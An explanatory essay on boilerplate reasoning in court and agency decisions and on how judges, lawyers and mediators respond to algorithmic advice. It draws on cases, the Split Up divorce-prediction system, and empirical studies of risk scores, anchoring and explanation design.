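In *Pepper v. Colvin* (2013), the Seventh Circuit held that boilerplate doesn't automatically discredit a decision that also gives information to justify the finding. Two case summaries by the Illinois State Bar Association show the difference such information makes. In *Minnock v. Colvin* (2015), the court reversed a denial in which, among other faults, the official had supported the credibility finding with boilerplate alone. In *Loveless v. Colvin*, similar wording didn't matter because the official had justified the finding from the evidence.

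In a 2019 appeal, the Seventh Circuit upheld a fourteen-page decision that contained the boilerplate. The official had also cited scans showing mild to moderate problems, normal strength, an intact memory and a fairly active daily life. Even without the boilerplate, a reader would have known why the claimant lost. The swap test likewise applies to the whole explanation. Paragraph 3 of article 489 of Brazil's Code similarly requires courts to read a decision as a whole and in good faith.

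A court can also uphold a decision if the mistake was harmless, meaning that it made no difference to the result. The court considered whether the mistake was harmless in the case of Nary Kheng, a Cambodian refugee whose appeal it heard with Parker's. The official had written that she had depression and post-traumatic stress disorder on the last day she was insured, and then that all her psychiatric problems had appeared after that day. Posner thought her case was "not a strong one", but not so weak that the court could overlook such reasoning.

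The agency can't supply better reasons on appeal. In both 2010 cases, its lawyers relied on medical opinions that the officials hadn't mentioned. Posner refused to consider them, citing a rule from a 1943 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, that an agency's lawyers may not defend its decision on grounds the agency itself didn't adopt. The rule makes sense because a capable advocate, or a language model, can easily find reasons for a result that someone else has already reached.

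The Social Security Administration had forbidden this kind of explanation long before *Parker*. In a 1996 ruling, it told its officials that neither a single conclusory statement about credibility nor a recital of the factors in the regulations was enough. Its *SSR 16-3p* (2016) replaced that ruling and dropped the word "credibility", partly to make clear that officials weren't judging a claimant's character, but kept both prohibitions.

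The stock sentence changed to match. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Barry L. Varnon v. Social Security Administration, Commissioner* (2026), the official had found the claimant's statements "not entirely consistent" with the evidence. That phrase is no more informative about weight than the old one. The court upheld the decision because the official had added that Varnon's condition hadn't progressed, that he retained various abilities and that his treatment had hardly changed. Appeal courts still check for the problem. When the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld the rejection of a claimant's testimony in October, it noted that the official hadn't relied on "vague or boilerplate explanations".

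### Detention orders in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights has criticised similar wording in orders that keep people in custody before trial. Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, national courts must give relevant and sufficient reasons for continuing to hold someone.

The two politicians in *Yağcı and Sargın v. Turkey* (1995) had returned to Turkey voluntarily to found a communist party, although they must have expected prosecution. A Turkish court repeatedly extended their detention in almost identical words, without explaining why they might flee. The European Court of Human Rights described the wording as "stereotyped" and found a violation. Any order that discussed the facts would have had to address the men's voluntary return, which was an obvious reason to doubt that they would flee.

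A suspect's circumstances change during two years in custody, as the police finish interviewing witnesses and secure the evidence. If repeated custody orders use the same wording throughout, their reasons don't depend on the facts, and perhaps not on the result either. The definition of claim-insensitivity covers only insensitivity to the result, because it holds the facts fixed.

*Buzadji v. Moldova* (2016) comes closer to a swap test. The Moldovan courts sometimes rejected the prosecutor's claims that Buzadji would flee or interfere with witnesses, and sometimes accepted them, with no apparent change in circumstances. The European Court found their reasons for detaining him stereotyped and abstract. The judges could either accept a bare statement that a suspect might flee or call it unproven, so it was compatible with either ruling. To explain why their rulings differed, they would have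 had to say what in Buzadji's situation made flight likely.

### The case for standard wording

Courts have good reasons to reuse text. A judge who restates settled law in her own words for every case may change its meaning by accident, and lawyers may then argue about whether she meant to. Standard wording also helps different judges apply the same test to similar claimants. Cardoso, though critical of borrowed reasoning, accepts that Brazilian courts face a conflict between handling a heavy caseload efficiently and giving reasons that the public can follow and check.

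Speed matters to the parties too. Someone waiting for disability benefits gains nothing when an official rewords the standard description of the two-step test for symptoms. The Social Security Administration lets officials use form orders for some decisions they make at the hearing that are wholly in the claimant's favour. In those cases the claimant has much less need of reasons.

A mistake in a template spreads to every decision that contains it, which weakens the argument about accuracy. The agency drafted the Bjornson sentence centrally, a practice that is supposed to catch such mistakes, but the sentence still referred to an assessment "above" that came later in the decision, and it misdescribed the order in which officials should reason.

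These arguments support using standard text to state the law, but not as the reason for a particular result. The courts draw the line in roughly the same place. Posner wrote in *Parker* that a decision must build "a logical bridge between the facts of the case and the outcome". Brazil's items I and V require the same link when a court cites a statute or precedent. The São Paulo state court's rules offer a workable compromise. They have long allowed an appeal judge to adopt the reasons in the judgment under appeal if it is well reasoned. After the 2015 Code, the court added that the judge must also consider any other arguments in the appeal that could undermine the conclusion.

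Split Up's explanations would do fairly well at the first part of this, because they quote the statute and connect it to a fact about the couple, such as the husband's much larger contribution. But *SSR 16-3p* requires "specific reasons for the weight given" to a claimant's symptoms, and Split Up would fail a similar rule for property cases because its fixed text doesn't show how much the contributions count. Similarly, when legal norms conflict, paragraph 2 of article 489 requires the judge to set out the general criteria used to balance them.

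Courts still don't require a claim value reason for the exact result. The official in *Varnon* found that the claimant could do light work. The three reasons the Eleventh Circuit picked out count against a finding that he couldn't work at all. As the court summarises them, though, they would fit nearly as well with a finding that he could do only sedentary work. This seems to be enough for an appeal court, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the exact result is right, as a divorcing couple probably does.

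### Why appeals can't show how common the fault is

*Martinez v. Astrue* (2011) reports that decisions refusing benefits "routinely" contained the credibility sentence without indicating which statements the official disbelieved. The Seventh Circuit was well placed to notice a pattern, but "routinely" isn't a count. Appeal judges see only the decisions that someone challenged, and claimants are probably more likely to bring a challenge when they have a lawyer and the decision is obviously poor. A good estimate would require taking a random sample of decisions, including unappealed ones and ones that granted benefits, and checking each for reasons that would have had to change with the result.

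The appeals also can't show whether stock reasons make people accept wrong decisions. Parker and Bjornson weren't persuaded, since they appealed. A claimant who read the same sentence, assumed the official was right and gave up would not appear in the law reports. Even among those who gave up, it would be hard to separate the effect of the wording from that of illness, a short deadline or the cost of a lawyer.

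### Reasons drafted by AI

Cardoso (2026), in *O dever de fundamentação e o uso de inteligência artificial*, reports that several Brazilian courts now routinely use AI to sort cases, find precedents and even draft decisions. In February 2025, the Superior Court of Justice introduced its own generative tool, STJ Logos, to help produce decisions faster. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts' administration, regulates such tools through its Resolution 615 of 2025. The resolution requires human supervision, traceable systems and transparency about their use, and it doesn't let judges delegate all their work to a machine.

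Cardoso worries that AI will produce only the appearance of reasoning, with correct statutes, plausible precedents and a proper structure, when no judge has really weighed the parties' arguments. He adds that supervision may not prevent this, because a judge can approve a draft without reconstructing its reasoning. Cardoso is an experienced judge making a legal argument, and he gives no figures on how many AI-assisted decisions have this fault.

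He expects AI to repeat old formulas, which item III could catch. That fear is reasonable for tools that reuse passages from earlier judgments, but a language model that can argue for either side poses a harder problem. Suppose it wrote specific reasons for giving the flat in Recife to Ana and different ones for giving it to João. Each text would pass item III, because neither would justify the other decision, and an appeal court would usually see only one.

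The best-known American examples of rulings prepared with help from generative AI so far involve factual errors and false quotations rather than stock reasons. In October 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley published letters from two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, who acknowledged that members of their staff had used generative AI to help prepare rulings the judges later withdrew. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors because they could compare the rulings with the documents.

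## How judges, lawyers and mediators use computer advice

Most divorcing couples never get a judge's decision. In 1997, Zeleznikow and Stranieri estimated that Australia had about 100,000 divorces a year, of which 5,000 led to litigation and 1,000 to a judgment. A program like Split Up could therefore affect far more couples through their lawyers and mediators than through a judge. But researchers have mostly studied judges, and mostly in criminal cases.

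### Judges

A judge has to give reasons, so a program that supplies them saves her some work. If she reads Split Up's figure of 65% for the husband and has no strong view of her own, she can put the program's line about past contributions and its section number into her judgment, since both are correct. She then never has to justify 65% in her own words. Doing so might have led her to change the figure, and an appeal court is unlikely to make up for that missing check.

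Research on judges' habits makes this plausible. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of how judges decide when they have many things to consider. In one, bail judges said they considered the charges and the defendant's record, employment and local ties, but they appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In another, US courts applied tests of up to thirteen factors in trademark disputes, but only two factors seemed to affect the results. A judge who relied on a program's figure in the same way could still list all the proper factors, which Split Up would supply.

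All of this is argument, since researchers don't seem to have measured how often judges adopt a program's reasons as their own, or whether their decisions get worse when they do.

Few judges may have had much opportunity yet. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) describes a survey sent to 502 judges, chosen at random from the 1,738 US federal judges, and 112 replied. According to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 61.6% of those who replied used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% did so daily and another 17% weekly, about 25 judges in total. The judges who didn't reply may use AI more or less than this, and using an AI tool for research is different from asking a program what to award.

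A number can also influence a judge who doesn't accept it, even if it comes without reasons. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced legal professionals chose sentences closer to a suggested number even when they knew it was random, including when they had thrown the dice themselves. Psychologists call this anchoring. Across legal-decision experiments with a control group, anchors shifted the numbers people chose by an average of 0.58 standard deviations, which is a moderate effect.

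Anchoring makes over-reliance harder to measure when the advice is a percentage. Suppose a judge would have given the husband 50% without advice, sees a mistaken recommendation of 65%, and awards 55%. The weight she has put on the advice is

$$\frac{\text{final} - \text{unaided}}{\text{advice} - \text{unaided}} = \frac{55-50}{65-50} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

A researcher who recorded only whether she accepted the program's figure would count this as a rejection. But the wrong advice still cost the wife $40,000 of the $800,000 being divided.

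The dice experiments also show that a number can influence an expert without any justification. So if judges moved towards Split Up's 65%, the figure alone might be the cause. The stock reasons could add to its influence or make no difference.

### Risk scores in criminal courts

The best field evidence on judges and computer advice comes from risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of one such tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, a judge there either requires cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which means that the defendant doesn't have to deposit any money. The tool produced a recommendation in all 1,891 cases, but the judge saw it in only about half of them, chosen at random. From the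 published counts, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations as follows:

| Tool's recommendation | Matched when the judge didn't see it | Matched when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in about 70% of cases when the judge did not see them, and seeing them raised that rate by only 5.6 percentage points. A court that looked only at the last column might therefore wrongly conclude that the judge followed the tool three quarters of the time. Even when the judge saw the recommendations, the judge rejected nearly half of those for cash bail.

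Seeing the recommendations did not significantly change how accurately the judge's decisions sorted defendants by what they would do if released without cash bail. Always following the tool would probably have been worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble, so the judge had good reason to ignore it fairly often.

Judges in another US city had less success overriding their tool. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises a study of bail decisions between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of the recommendations to detain one. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate, so that a lenient judge wouldn't look bad just for releasing more people. About 90% of judges did worse than the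 algorithm. On average, misconduct among the defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm's choices. The researchers, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, add in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that most judges' overrides were no better than random, so these judges would have done better to rely on the advice more.

The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information it didn't have, such as whether a defendant misused drugs. A good family judge might similarly know something about a couple that isn't among Split Up's inputs.

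Judges may also agree with a risk score but reject the recommendation based on it, because they have a different aim. Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders who scored just above and just below the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative to custody were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. However, fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative received one, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges were often lenient with young offenders whose scores were high, probably because they thought young people were less to blame.

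Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this research that there is little sign of judges relying too much on computers. That seems to answer the fear that judges will simply do what the program recommends. But judges who often override the program could still be relying on it too much, if they accept most of its wrong advice.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a natural experiment by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence based on a calculation. Officials sometimes got the calculation wrong, and the researchers used these errors to test whether the recommendation itself affected judges. Recommendations that were too high or too low by mistake did change the sentences. This is better evidence of over-reliance than any override rate, because real judges were deciding real cases. It is also fairly close to the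 situation with Split Up, because the general argument for following the guidelines would have been the same whether or not the calculation was correct.

The largest recent experiment involved a writing and research assistant instead of a score. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first got a custom assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, this came to 1,848 extra cases a year, or 6.3%.

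Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the extra speed didn't lead to obviously worse decisions. But the appeal rate would hardly change if a judge awarded 60% instead of 55% and both were within her discretion. The judges mostly used JudgeGPT to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would respond to a recommended result.

### Separating an explanation from a score

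None of these studies isolates the effect of an explanation. In Wisconsin, the judge saw either both the tool's scores and its recommendation or neither, so the 5.6-point change is their combined effect. If a paragraph of reasons had been included with them, the design could not have shown whether it increased the judge's agreement, reduced it or went unread.

Comparing two courts wouldn't solve the problem either, because reliance depends on much besides the explanation's text. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. A researcher who introduced a new explanation just before the vote might have attributed the increase to it.

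A policy change in Kentucky unintentionally came close to isolating the effect of a recommendation on judges. Bail judges there already had access to risk scores when, in June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail if the score was low or moderate. The recommendation followed automatically from the score, so it gave judges no new information about the defendant. Even so, decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

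Part of that increase arose because the policy also required judges to consider the scores, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes an increase of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself in cases near the cut-off. Her explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point out that they had followed official advice if a released defendant went on to commit a crime.

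A stock reason could work in a similar way. A judge who knows the facts learns nothing from "Past contributions are rewarded" about whether 65% is right, but the sentence might make 65% easier to defend. She could then adopt the figure without finding the explanation convincing. The comparison is limited because judges could learn from Kentucky's recommendation what the state wanted them to do in that case, and they can't learn this from Split Up's text.

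Searches of the research on judges and lawyers found no trial that gave legal professionals the same explanation with opposite outputs. Such a trial could show each participant a program's figure of either 40% or 65% for the same couple, with or without Split Up's stock text, and ask for their own percentage. If the text made the figures more influential, the average answers of the 40% and 65% groups would be further apart with the text than without it.

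### Lawyers

Family lawyers often advise clients on whether to accept an offer. Suppose a husband offers his wife 35% of their $800,000, and her lawyer runs the case through Split Up, which also gives the husband 65%. The lawyer looks up section 79(4), cited in Split Up's explanation, confirms that courts must consider contributions, and advises her client to accept. If a judge would have divided the property equally, that advice costs the wife $120,000. Checking the explanation doesn't help the lawyer, because it is only a statement of the law.

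Lawyers have some protection that clients don't. A lawyer who has settled dozens of similar cases will have her own idea of a normal result, and the opposing lawyer is paid to dispute her figure. The risk is probably greatest when a lawyer is junior or working outside her usual field, and when both sides rely on the same program. This too is based on argument rather than measurement.

Lawyers use AI more than they did. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports a rise from 30% to 62% in two years, with legal research the most common use. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of lawyers at law firms reported using it for work at least once a week. The share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. These surveys don't measure how often lawyers accept wrong advice, and most of the use they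 count probably doesn't involve predicting what a court would award.

Experience with AI may be teaching future lawyers to look for a different fault, fabricated citations. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about checking AI's work. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who never had. The survey can't establish that finding fabrications led students to check more, since students who check more will also find more fabrications. But if lawyers learn mainly to check whether a cited authority exists, they will be poorly prepared for Split Up, because the statute and precedent it cites are real.

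In the most informative recent experiment with people trained in law, participants could check the advice they were given. The Los Angeles Superior Court handles as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases, where the plaintiff can win because the debtor hasn't responded. Its research attorneys have about four minutes to check that each request meets more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for this work (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). It marks each requirement as satisfied or not and explains why, with quotations from the case file.

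The researchers tested the assistant on 66 law students, who trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the students, chosen at random, had the assistant. Averaged over the study's seven requirements, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and took about a quarter less time. In 18 cases, the plaintiff had asked for more in the request for judgment than in the original complaint. Students caught 94% of these with the assistant and 61% without it.

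Students with the assistant sometimes relied on it too much, following a wrong recommendation in a case that students without it had judged correctly. But they corrected most of its mistakes, and the benefit from its correct advice was larger than the harm from its errors. On the rule about the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught 12 of the 19 defects and the others caught 13, a difference too small to mean much.

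The assistant's explanations would pass the swap test. In the published example, it marks a requirement as satisfied because the complaint gives 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment, and it quotes the sentence. That explanation would make no sense under "not satisfied". A student can also check it by opening the page, which isn't possible with a percentage split. But the experiment didn't test recommendations without explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the quotations.

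Worledge and colleagues summarise an earlier trial in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI help. Highlighting the important passages cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The highlights sent readers to the document itself, whereas a summary can leave them relying on someone else's account of it. Neither kind of help recommended a decision, so the trial is only indirect evidence about explanations.

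### Mediators

A mediator helps a couple reach an agreement and can't impose one. A program's figure might have more influence when it comes from her than from a lawyer, because neither spouse is paying her to win. The wife will expect a figure of 65% to favour the husband if his lawyer proposes it, but both spouses may treat it as a neutral starting point if the mediator tells them it came from a program trained on past judgments and cites the section of the Act. "Past contributions are rewarded" also sounds fair to both sides, since it leaves open who should get more.

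In 1981, the negotiation experts Roger Fisher and William Ury advised negotiators to know their best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), the best they can do if the talks fail. For a divorcing spouse, that usually means going to court. Split Up's developers, Zeleznikow and Stranieri, proposed using the system to work out each spouse's BATNA by predicting what the court would award.

This is a good idea if the prediction is right, because a spouse who doesn't know what a court would do can't tell whether an offer is worth accepting. In a later submission to the Australian Law Reform Commission, Zeleznikow listed the BATNA first among the things intelligent advice could help clients with. He also suggested using such systems for "reality testing", to correct unrealistic hopes, and for trying out hypothetical facts. Unlike the stock warrant, changing a fact and seeing how the figure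 changes would at least show a couple how much weight the program gives that fact, though not whether a judge would give it the same weight.

A wrong prediction moves the whole negotiation. Write $P$ for the value of the property, $s$ for the husband's predicted share in court and $c$ for what each spouse would spend on getting there. The husband should accept any amount $h$ that is at least what he would have left after a trial, and the wife should accept any split that leaves her at least as well off as a trial would. Both conditions hold when

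$$sP - c \;\le\; h \;\le\; sP + c.$$

Suppose they have $800,000 to divide and a trial would cost each of them $40,000:

| | Husband's share in court | Settlements that look better than court to both |
|---|---|---|
| Program's prediction | 65% | Husband gets $480,000 to $560,000 |
| What the judge would do | 50% | Husband gets $360,000 to $440,000 |

The two ranges don't overlap. Any deal based on the prediction leaves the wife with between $240,000 and $320,000, when a trial would have left her with $360,000 after costs. She would still believe she had done at least as well as she could have in court. With these numbers, the ranges stop overlapping once the prediction is wrong by more than ten percentage points. In the developers' own tests, roughly one prediction in eight was wrong by about that much or more, and the couple couldn't tell from the explanation that theirs was wrong.

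Nobody appears to have measured whether couples bargain this way from a program's figure. Anchoring research makes some influence likely, but also suggests that a competing number would weaken it. When 475 German law students read sentencing recommendations from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, both affected the sentences they chose, regardless of the order. Without opposing lawyers to offer their own numbers, a couple may hear only the mediator's.

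There is little evidence about how mediators use AI. In Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, Sarah Cole, a law professor who studies this for the International Academy of Mediators, says that her survey of about 200 conference attendees had drawn around 36 responses. She has found that mediators use AI almost entirely to prepare for sessions and hardly ever during them. Busy mediators have it summarise the parties' briefs, which she thinks leads to "some anchoring". Others give it anonymised facts and ask what settlement they should propose, sometimes before they have formed their own view. Forming a view first probably matters, because a mediator who already has a figure in mind can notice if the program's is different.

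The National Academy of Arbitrators (2025) surveyed 219 of its members in late 2024 and found low use of AI and many ethical concerns, though the technology changes quickly and these results may be out of date. *Expanding the shadow of the law* (2025) reports on 275 dispute resolution professionals, mostly in the United States and Europe. It found strong support for AI tools in business disputes, but the parties still wanted human judges.

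Cole also describes a mediator who has AI write a full arbitrator's opinion from each side's perspective. He privately shows each party the opinion in which they lose and tells them that AI wrote it. Cole calls the effect "very compelling". Reading it may well help someone who has never taken the other side's case seriously. But the software will write a losing opinion for whichever party the mediator chooses, so receiving one is no evidence that an arbitrator would rule that way. The parties would see this more easily if he showed each of them both opinions.

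## Design changes and user training

By 2001, Stranieri and colleagues, who developed Split Up, had revised their scheme to include a place for the missing reason. This claim value reason supports the particular result. The scheme also separates the reasons for relevance from the inference procedure, which can be a set of rules, a neural network or a person's own judgement.

### A reason for 65%

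With these parts filled in, the explanation for the divorcing husband might read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The husband is likely to receive 65% |
| Reason for relevance | Section 79(4) makes past contributions relevant |
| Inference procedure | A neural network trained on 103 judgments |
| Claim value reason | He gets more than half because he contributed much more than his wife, both directly and indirectly. He doesn't get 75% because she did as much in the home as he did, and their future needs are similar. |

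The facts in the last row come from the published example, but the reasoning is invented. It improves on "Past contributions are rewarded" because a reader who saw the row with the numbers blanked out could rule out 40% and probably 50%. To choose between 60% and 70%, she would still need a comparison, such as "judges usually gave 60% when the husband had contributed 'more', and this husband contributed 'much more'." The developers had so few past cases that they often couldn't have offered one.

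The bigger difficulty is that the network doesn't supply a reason. Stranieri and colleagues accept that nobody can state a reason for an inference whose workings aren't visible, and they describe the claim value reason as a reason for whatever value came out. Someone therefore has to write the reason after the network produces a value. If the network had produced 55%, the same writer could have used the same facts to explain that the wife's work in the home kept the husband's share close to half, and this would have sounded just as sensible. A language model could write such an explanation for each of the 13 possible percentages, and all of them would pass the swap test.

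One safeguard is for a developer to test the reason by changing the fact it cites and running the program again. If the wife's equal share of the housework kept the figure below 75%, then changing only that fact in the husband's favour should raise it. If the figure stays at 65%, the reason is wrong about this program and shouldn't be on the screen.

Experts who haven't seen the network's answer might be a better source of reasons. The same research group built GetAid, which helped a government legal aid service predict whether an applicant would win in court. Its experts couldn't easily state rules for combining the facts, so the developers presented a panel with every combination as a hypothetical case, asked for the likely decision, and trained neural networks on the answers. A panel could similarly choose Split Up's final percentage for each combination and add a sentence of reasons.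 At 15 minutes per combination, all 125 would take about 31 hours, compared with the 13 hours one expert spent on the original diagrams. The program could display the stored reason when its figure matched the panel's and warn the user when it didn't. This wouldn't catch mistakes that the panel shared, and experts who struggle to state rules may also struggle to say why a couple should get 65% and not 60%.

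Better reasons may not lead readers to reject more wrong figures. Stranieri and colleagues report no trial with readers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice improved "appropriate reliance", which counts both following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The improvement came from people following right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

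### Embrace: leaving the conclusion to a person

Stranieri and colleagues avoided the problem in a different way in Embrace, their system for Australian refugee law. The Refugee Review Tribunal heard appeals from people whom the government had refused refugee status. Like the Family Law Act, the United Nations convention it applied lists factors without weights. Embrace organises the reasoning into more than 200 generic arguments, which the developers drew up with tribunal members. None of these arguments has an automated inference procedure, so the member decides, for example, whether an applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, and the program records her answer and assembles a draft decision.

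Embrace never recommends a result, so the member has no recommendation to over-rely on and must weigh the facts herself. A judge who uses Split Up can skip that step by adopting its figure.

The draft decisions are a weak point. The developers describe them as plausible, and they contain reasons for relevance written before the case began. In the underlying model, adding a claim value reason is optional, so a busy member could leave it out and still get a document that looked finished, with the same stock reasons whichever way she had decided. Embrace's designers could fix this by preventing the software from producing a draft until she has entered a reason for her conclusion.

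Divorcing couples and their mediators use a program like Split Up to find out what a court would do, but a system that makes no inferences can't predict that.

### "What change would make it 55%?"

A program that does give a figure can at least show how the figure depends on the facts. Only 12 possible cases differ from the husband's in just one of Split Up's three final data items. The program could run all of them in a moment and display the results. With invented figures, part of the list might look like this:

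| Change to the husband's case | New figure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| He contributed "more" instead of "much more" | 60% |
| He contributed "about the same" | 50% |
| The wife's future needs are much greater | 55% |
| The marriage is wealthier than average | 65% |

The fourth row is a counterfactual explanation, and it answers the question in the heading above. The third row supports a contrastive explanation, that he gets 65% rather than 50% because he contributed much more, not about the same. Prajescu and Confalonieri call an explanation like the last row "semi-factual" because it identifies a fact that could have been different without affecting the outcome. They also describe LORE, a method that finds rules of this kind by observing only a system's inputs and outputs, so an outsider could use it on a program whose workings are secret.

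The list can expose some mistakes. If the program had given this couple 50% and the rest of the list were the same, the husband's share would appear to rise to 60% when he contributed less. Even a reader without legal training would see that something was wrong. A list like this would also have revealed that the neural networks trained on an invented pensioners' benefit would have paid it to a woman of 30. But if a network gives too little weight to contributions in every case, the whole list is wrong but still looks consistent. The list shows the user how the program weighs the facts, but the user has to find out elsewhere how a judge would weigh them.

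There is little evidence from readers. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that contrastive explanations of a type of planning software were significantly shorter than full ones. It also describes an earlier study by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars, in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's understanding but did make them better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) summarise other research more favourably, saying that contrastive and deliberately incomplete explanations reduced over-reliance.

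Developers should compute counterfactuals by running the program instead of asking a language model what would change its decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from a few facts, then asked each to change the facts so that its own prediction would flip. The datasets were small enough for the researchers to get a prediction for every possible input, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each prediction.

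When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the prediction, the models nearly always gave one, but it was usually far too big. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often gave the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to change too little. On the income task, the share of changes that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36% on average. A husband who asked such a model what would bring his share down to 55% might get an answer that would leave it at 65%.

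These were models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, the share of changes that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of a model's size. Mayne and colleagues, however, saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) gives an example of the failure, in which a model rewrote a maths problem so that the answer would be 25, then solved its own version and got 26. A simple remedy is for the software to put each changed case back through the model in a fresh conversation and display only the changes that work.

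### What EU law requires

A European court has considered this kind of explanation in a dispute about a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet explained that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" in working out her score, an explanation it could have given for any score. An Austrian court thought that the information CK received suggested she was creditworthy, which contradicted the assessment.

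The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the specific result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because people can't readily understand them. "Past contributions are rewarded" would probably fail too, because it states a principle of Australian law and doesn't describe what the network did.

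The judgment is cautious about explanations based on changed facts. Under paragraph 62, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This is one kind of explanation that a national court may accept, but companies have no general duty to provide it. The formal answer at the end of the judgment doesn't mention it. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that doesn't bind the court, describes it slightly more favourably, as something that "could in particular be appropriate".

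The right also covers only decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It does not apply when a judge reads a program's figure and then makes up her own mind. The boundary is unclear, though, because the same court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right might therefore still apply when an official nearly always follows a program's recommendation.

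A company can't refuse to explain just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Even with a full explanation, CK would learn only how the company reached her score, and she would still have to work out whether it was fair.

### Arguments for and against each result

In the last section's example, a mediator showed each party an opinion in which that party lost. A program could show the user both opinions. The best evidence for doing so comes from *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), in which 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts on a mock social network and chose the legal provision that each post broke. One group saw a single recommended provision with a short reason. Another saw arguments for and against several provisions,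 with none selected, and a third had no AI help. Everyone with AI help got good advice about one illegal post and bad advice about another.

| | One recommendation with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

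The 28-point gap in the first row is large, and chance can't plausibly explain it. The gap in the second row may well be due to chance. If both gaps are taken at face value, the two-sided design would produce more correct answers overall whenever more than about one in seven recommendations was wrong. Participants took roughly half a minute longer with it.

When the advice in the two-sided group was bad, the wrong provision came with the stronger supporting arguments, so participants did well to resist the advice. The benefit was greatest when the wrong provision was closely related to the right one, which is also the mistake a lawyer would find hardest to spot.

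It isn't clear how much the arguments themselves helped. The two-sided group also had no highlighted recommendation to follow, and that alone might explain much of the result. People who got either kind of help also didn't write better reasons for their reports than people who got none. That is a serious limitation for a judge, who has to give reasons as well as reach a result.

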